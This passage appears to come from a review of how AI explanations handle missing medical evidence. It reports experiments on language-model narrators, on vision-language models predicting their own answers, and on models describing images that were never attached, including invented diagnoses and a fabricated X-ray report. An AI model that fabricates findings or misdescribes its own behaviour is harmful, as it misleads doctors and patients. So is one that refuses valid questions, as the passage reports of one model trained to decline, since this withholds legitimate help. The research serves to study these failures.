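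These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 allow a delay until August 2028. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but only for a separate list of uses, such as emergency triage. A dementia model wouldn't fall under that right just because it is a medical device.

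## Can written explanations say what missing evidence would change?

A doctor with an incomplete record may want to know whether another test is worth ordering. A written explanation might include a statement such as "a PET scan is unlikely to change this assessment". Researchers can check that statement by restoring a masked scan. The explanation can come from a language model that turns another model's contribution scores into a report, or from a vision-language model (one that takes images and text) that explains its own answer. In experiments on both kinds of model, statements about missing inputs were often wrong.

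### Turning scores into a report

Written reports are easier to follow than tables of scores. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, rated reports based on Shapley values at 0.79 for how well a reader could understand them, compared with 0.27 for the values alone.

Researchers often check such a report against the table it came from, but a report that matches the table perfectly can still mislead a doctor about a test the patient never had. The evaluator in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), for example, compares each feature's rank, sign and value with the table. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that every model it tested restated at least 90% of the feature values correctly.

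Kamalov examined this problem with the dementia model described earlier, using four language models, called narrators, to write the reports. Each narrator received the predicted risk, its uncertainty, the Shapley values, some of the patient's measurements and a list of the available modalities, and had to write at most 200 words for a memory-clinic doctor. Three narrators were small open-weight Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a proprietary model from September 2026.

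There were four prompts:

1. The unconstrained prompt didn't mention that anything was missing. The narrator had to notice that a modality in the score table wasn't on the list of available ones.
2. The explicit prompt named the missing modalities and told the narrator to mention them.
3. The structured prompt was a template with fields for the missing modalities and the expected effect of obtaining each one.
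4. The verified prompt used the same template, but a program checked the claims and returned any that failed, with the reason, for up to three rounds of revision.

Forty participants, sixteen patterns of available data and five versions of the dementia model gave 3,200 reports for each combination of narrator and prompt, or 51,200 in total. A statement about the value of a missing test was correct if it predicted a change and restoring the test changed the model's risk estimate by at least 10 percentage points, or if it predicted no change and the estimate changed by less than that.

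| Prompt | Missing modalities acknowledged, open-weight | Missing modalities acknowledged, Claude | Value of missing test correct, open-weight | Value of missing test correct, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Explicit | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Structured | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Verified | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing modalities made the open-weight narrators acknowledge them far more often. The share of claims that cited a missing modality as evidence also fell from 2.1% to 0.1%. But in at least 3% of the open-weight reports on complete records, the narrator wrongly reported that a modality was missing. This never happened with the template, where the narrator could enter "none".

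Naming the missing modalities didn't help narrators judge whether a test was worth having. Restoring the test changed the prediction by 10 points in only 26% of the cases the open-weight narrators commented on, averaged over the four prompts. A narrator that always wrote "this test would not change the assessment" would therefore have been right about 74% of the time, more often than these narrators were even after verification.

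### Why the scores can't answer the question

Suppose two linear models treat cognitive scores identically, but one gives PET a large weight and the other ignores it. For a patient without a PET scan, both models use the average PET measurement, and the Shapley values use the same average as their reference. The two tables of Shapley values are then identical, with a zero for PET, but a real scan could change only the first model's prediction. A narrator given only the table can't tell which model it is describing.

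With another substitute or reference, PET's score may be nonzero, but it still measures the effect of the substitute, not of a real scan. Even with exact information about how the model works, a narrator couldn't determine whether the scan would be positive or negative.

Narrators used the scores anyway. In some reports, they argued that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, even though that contribution came entirely from the substitute for the missing scan. They thus repeated the phantom attribution from the score table in their explanations.

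Kamalov estimated the size of this effect with a regression on the open-weight reports. As the phantom share rises from 0% to 100%, the odds that a claim cites a missing modality as evidence double, and the odds that a statement about a missing test is correct fall by 57%. Real differences in phantom share are much smaller. By the same estimates, a 20-point increase raises the odds of citing a missing modality by about 15% and lowers the odds of a correct statement about a missing test by about 16%.

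Verification improved the statements because the checking program had access to the restored scan. But the study scored the statements against the same restorations, so the 99.9% score shows that Claude could correct a statement after learning it was wrong, not that it could predict a scan's effect. The open-weight narrators often couldn't correct their statements, and 10% of their reports still failed a check after three rounds.

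A patient who has never had a scan has no result to restore, but a hospital could run the model with several plausible PET results and report, for example, that the predicted risk would be 25% after a negative scan and 50% after a positive one. Kamalov recommends basing statements about missing tests on actual runs of the model, or omitting those statements. The runs would be only as good as the plausible values, but they would show the doctor how the predicted risk could change with the scan result, which the score table doesn't show.

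### Limits of the validation

Kamalov originally planned for two people to annotate 200 reports and two physicians to rate 50. Instead, he used language models as judges and had Claude Fable 5.1 annotate 50 open-weight reports, which one physician then reviewed. The physician confirmed every annotation unchanged, but agreeing with a draft is easier than annotating from scratch, as Kamalov acknowledges.

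Even so, the 50 reports showed serious gaps in the automatic checks. In 27 of them, the narrator got the direction of an effect wrong or misstated a fact about the patient, and the program flagged none of these errors. Fifteen reports included a comment on the value of a missing test, but the program found only one of those comments. For the open-weight narrators, the accuracies of 39% and 27% with the first two prompts come from 217 and 149 statements in 9,600 reports each, so they may not represent what the narrators wrote. The template's figures are more reliable because they come from thousands of statements.

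Two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, therefore judged whether a sample of 1,626 reports stated the direction of effects correctly. They judged 86% to 88% of the open-weight narrators' claims correct, whichever prompt was used, so verification hadn't helped. Larger narrators did better. With the template, accuracy was 74% for the smallest open-weight model and 92% for the largest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no errors. However, the judges came from the same company as Sonnet 5.5, and they could be checked against only 24 annotated reports, whose annotations one of the judges had drafted.

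Masking seems less of a problem. For 60 people whose data really lacked some modalities, the open-weight narrators acknowledged the gaps about as often as in the masking experiment. But there was no way to check the narrators' statements about the value of a missing test, because these people had no data to restore.

### Asking a model about its own missing input

Javadov and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can predict how a missing input would affect their own answers. They gave a model one of two inputs and asked for its answer, the answer it would give with both inputs, and whether the available input was sufficient. Then they supplied both inputs and compared the model's new answer with the one it had predicted. They tested eight open-weight models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

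The tasks differ in how the two inputs relate:

- In the mixed task, the model predicts a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Which input matters more varies from film to film.
- The two redundant tasks are the mathematical problems described earlier, with the same content as text and as an image.
- In the unique task, the model answers a question about a driving scene photographed by six cameras. The researchers split the cameras into two groups of three, only one of which includes the view that annotators marked as supporting the answer.

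With ten models, four tasks and either input missing, there were 80 settings. The table gives the median share of answers that changed.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres (mixed) | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Odd or even functions (redundant) | 0% | 7.4% |
| Network flow (redundant) | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes (unique) | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 settings, restoring the input changed more answers than the model had predicted. In the other two, it changed none. On the redundant tasks, the models correctly identified that the second input contained nothing new, but they mispredicted how it would affect their answers.

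The models could also warn that the available input was insufficient. Among driving answers that later changed, they had given this warning 59% of the time in the median setting, compared with 14% for films. Film answers given with a warning changed 78% of the time, but about 70% of all film answers changed, so random warnings would have been right nearly as often.

The film result probably exaggerates the effect of the missing input. An answer counts as changed if the model adds or drops a single genre, and asking the open-weight models for an explanation changed about 60% of their genre lists even with the same inputs. The gap between predicted and actual change remained when both sides of the comparison used the same prompt. It also remained, though much smaller, when lists with at least 50% overlap counted as the same answer. For the open-weight models, the median actual change was then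 22%, compared with a prediction of 0.4%.

The prompt's wording also affects how much models underestimate change, but their tendency to underestimate it seems robust. The original prompt included a sentence telling models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and calling this "the expected answer" in that case. When the researchers removed this sentence for two large open-weight models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10% to 32%, still well below the actual 69%. They also tried four alternative wordings in 16 settings each. Actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of these 64 tests, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four.

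These explanations can also understate how often a model's answer depends on a combination of inputs. For 14% of films, models given both the plot and the poster wrote that neither alone would have produced the same answer. The actual figure was 38%, though unstable genre lists probably inflate it.

The models were better at locating evidence than at predicting their own behaviour. When an explanation credited only one of the two camera groups, that group contained the annotated view 97% of the time. So an explanation can point to the right evidence without correctly describing what the model would do without it.

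### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

A model may also fail to detect that an input is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked vision-language models 200 questions about images without attaching any. More than 60% of the time on average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as though an image were attached. GPT-5, for instance, wrote a formal radiology report that described a nonexistent chest X-ray as normal. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so current rates may differ.

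The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, but supplied no images. They wrote in the prompt that one image was attached, in the format that software uses when there is one. The model diagnosed disease far more often than it reported normal results, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This is like phantom attribution in words, since the model invents findings for the missing image and then treats them as evidence.

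Accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. These percentages include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is 70% accurate with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a benchmark's questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the questions themselves must contain strong clues to the answers. The model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. A correct answer with a convincing description of an X-ray is therefore not enough to show that a model used the X-ray.

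Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. They prove that the lowest training loss a model can reach while ignoring images exceeds the lowest loss overall by exactly $I(A;V \mid Q)$, the information that image $V$ adds about answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. This is the image's leave-one-out score when the value function is mutual information. If the answers can mostly be guessed from the questions, ignoring the images raises the loss only slightly. Training data also rarely include examples of how to respond when an image is missing.

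Their remedy is to train models to decline to answer when an image is blank or unrelated to the question. This reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. But one model also declined 4–25% of questions with valid images, depending on the training run.

Partly degraded images cause similar problems. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gradually blurred medical images that Google's MedGemma had classified correctly, or added noise to them. They identified the first level of damage at which the share of confident, correct answers was no higher than always giving the same answer would achieve. At that level, MedGemma could decline to answer, but it still gave a diagnosis or other definite answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

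A model can reasonably give the same answer with and without an image if the text contains the same information. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the two answers to identify suspect ones, but an unchanged answer isn't always a fault.

### Do explanations overstate or understate the value of missing evidence?

The open-weight narrators overstated how often a missing test would change the assessment. They predicted a change in 71% of their statements, but restoring the test changed the assessment in only 26%. The vision-language models that explained their own answers understated the effect of missing evidence.

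Kamalov reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 also understated the value of missing tests, because 76% of its statements predicted no change. But "no change" was usually the right answer, since restoring the test left the prediction within 10 points for 83% of all Claude's statements. The published counts imply that Claude wrongly predicted a change about 456 times and wrongly ruled one out about 91 times. They support only the weaker claim that Claude missed a larger share of the real changes than the open-weight narrators did, about 11% compared with 5%. These figures combine all four prompts, so Claude may have understated more often when it wrote without a template.

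Claude's accuracy of 6% with the explicit prompt may also be misleading. The accuracy figures include nearly 400 statements that are missing from the counts of predicted changes. Judging from the totals, almost all of these statements were counted as wrong, but they may have been too vague to predict either outcome.

The direction of the error also depends on what researchers count as a change. With a threshold of 5 points instead of 10, Claude missed 28% to 70% of the changes, depending on the modality. Javadov and colleagues counted any change in the final answer. Their main prompt also presented a repeated answer as normal, which probably encouraged models to predict no change.

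A patient could have an unnecessary lumbar puncture if an explanation overstates the test's value, or miss a useful scan if it understates the scan's value. Because explanations err in both directions, doctors can't correct for the errors by assuming that a test's value is always overstated or always understated.
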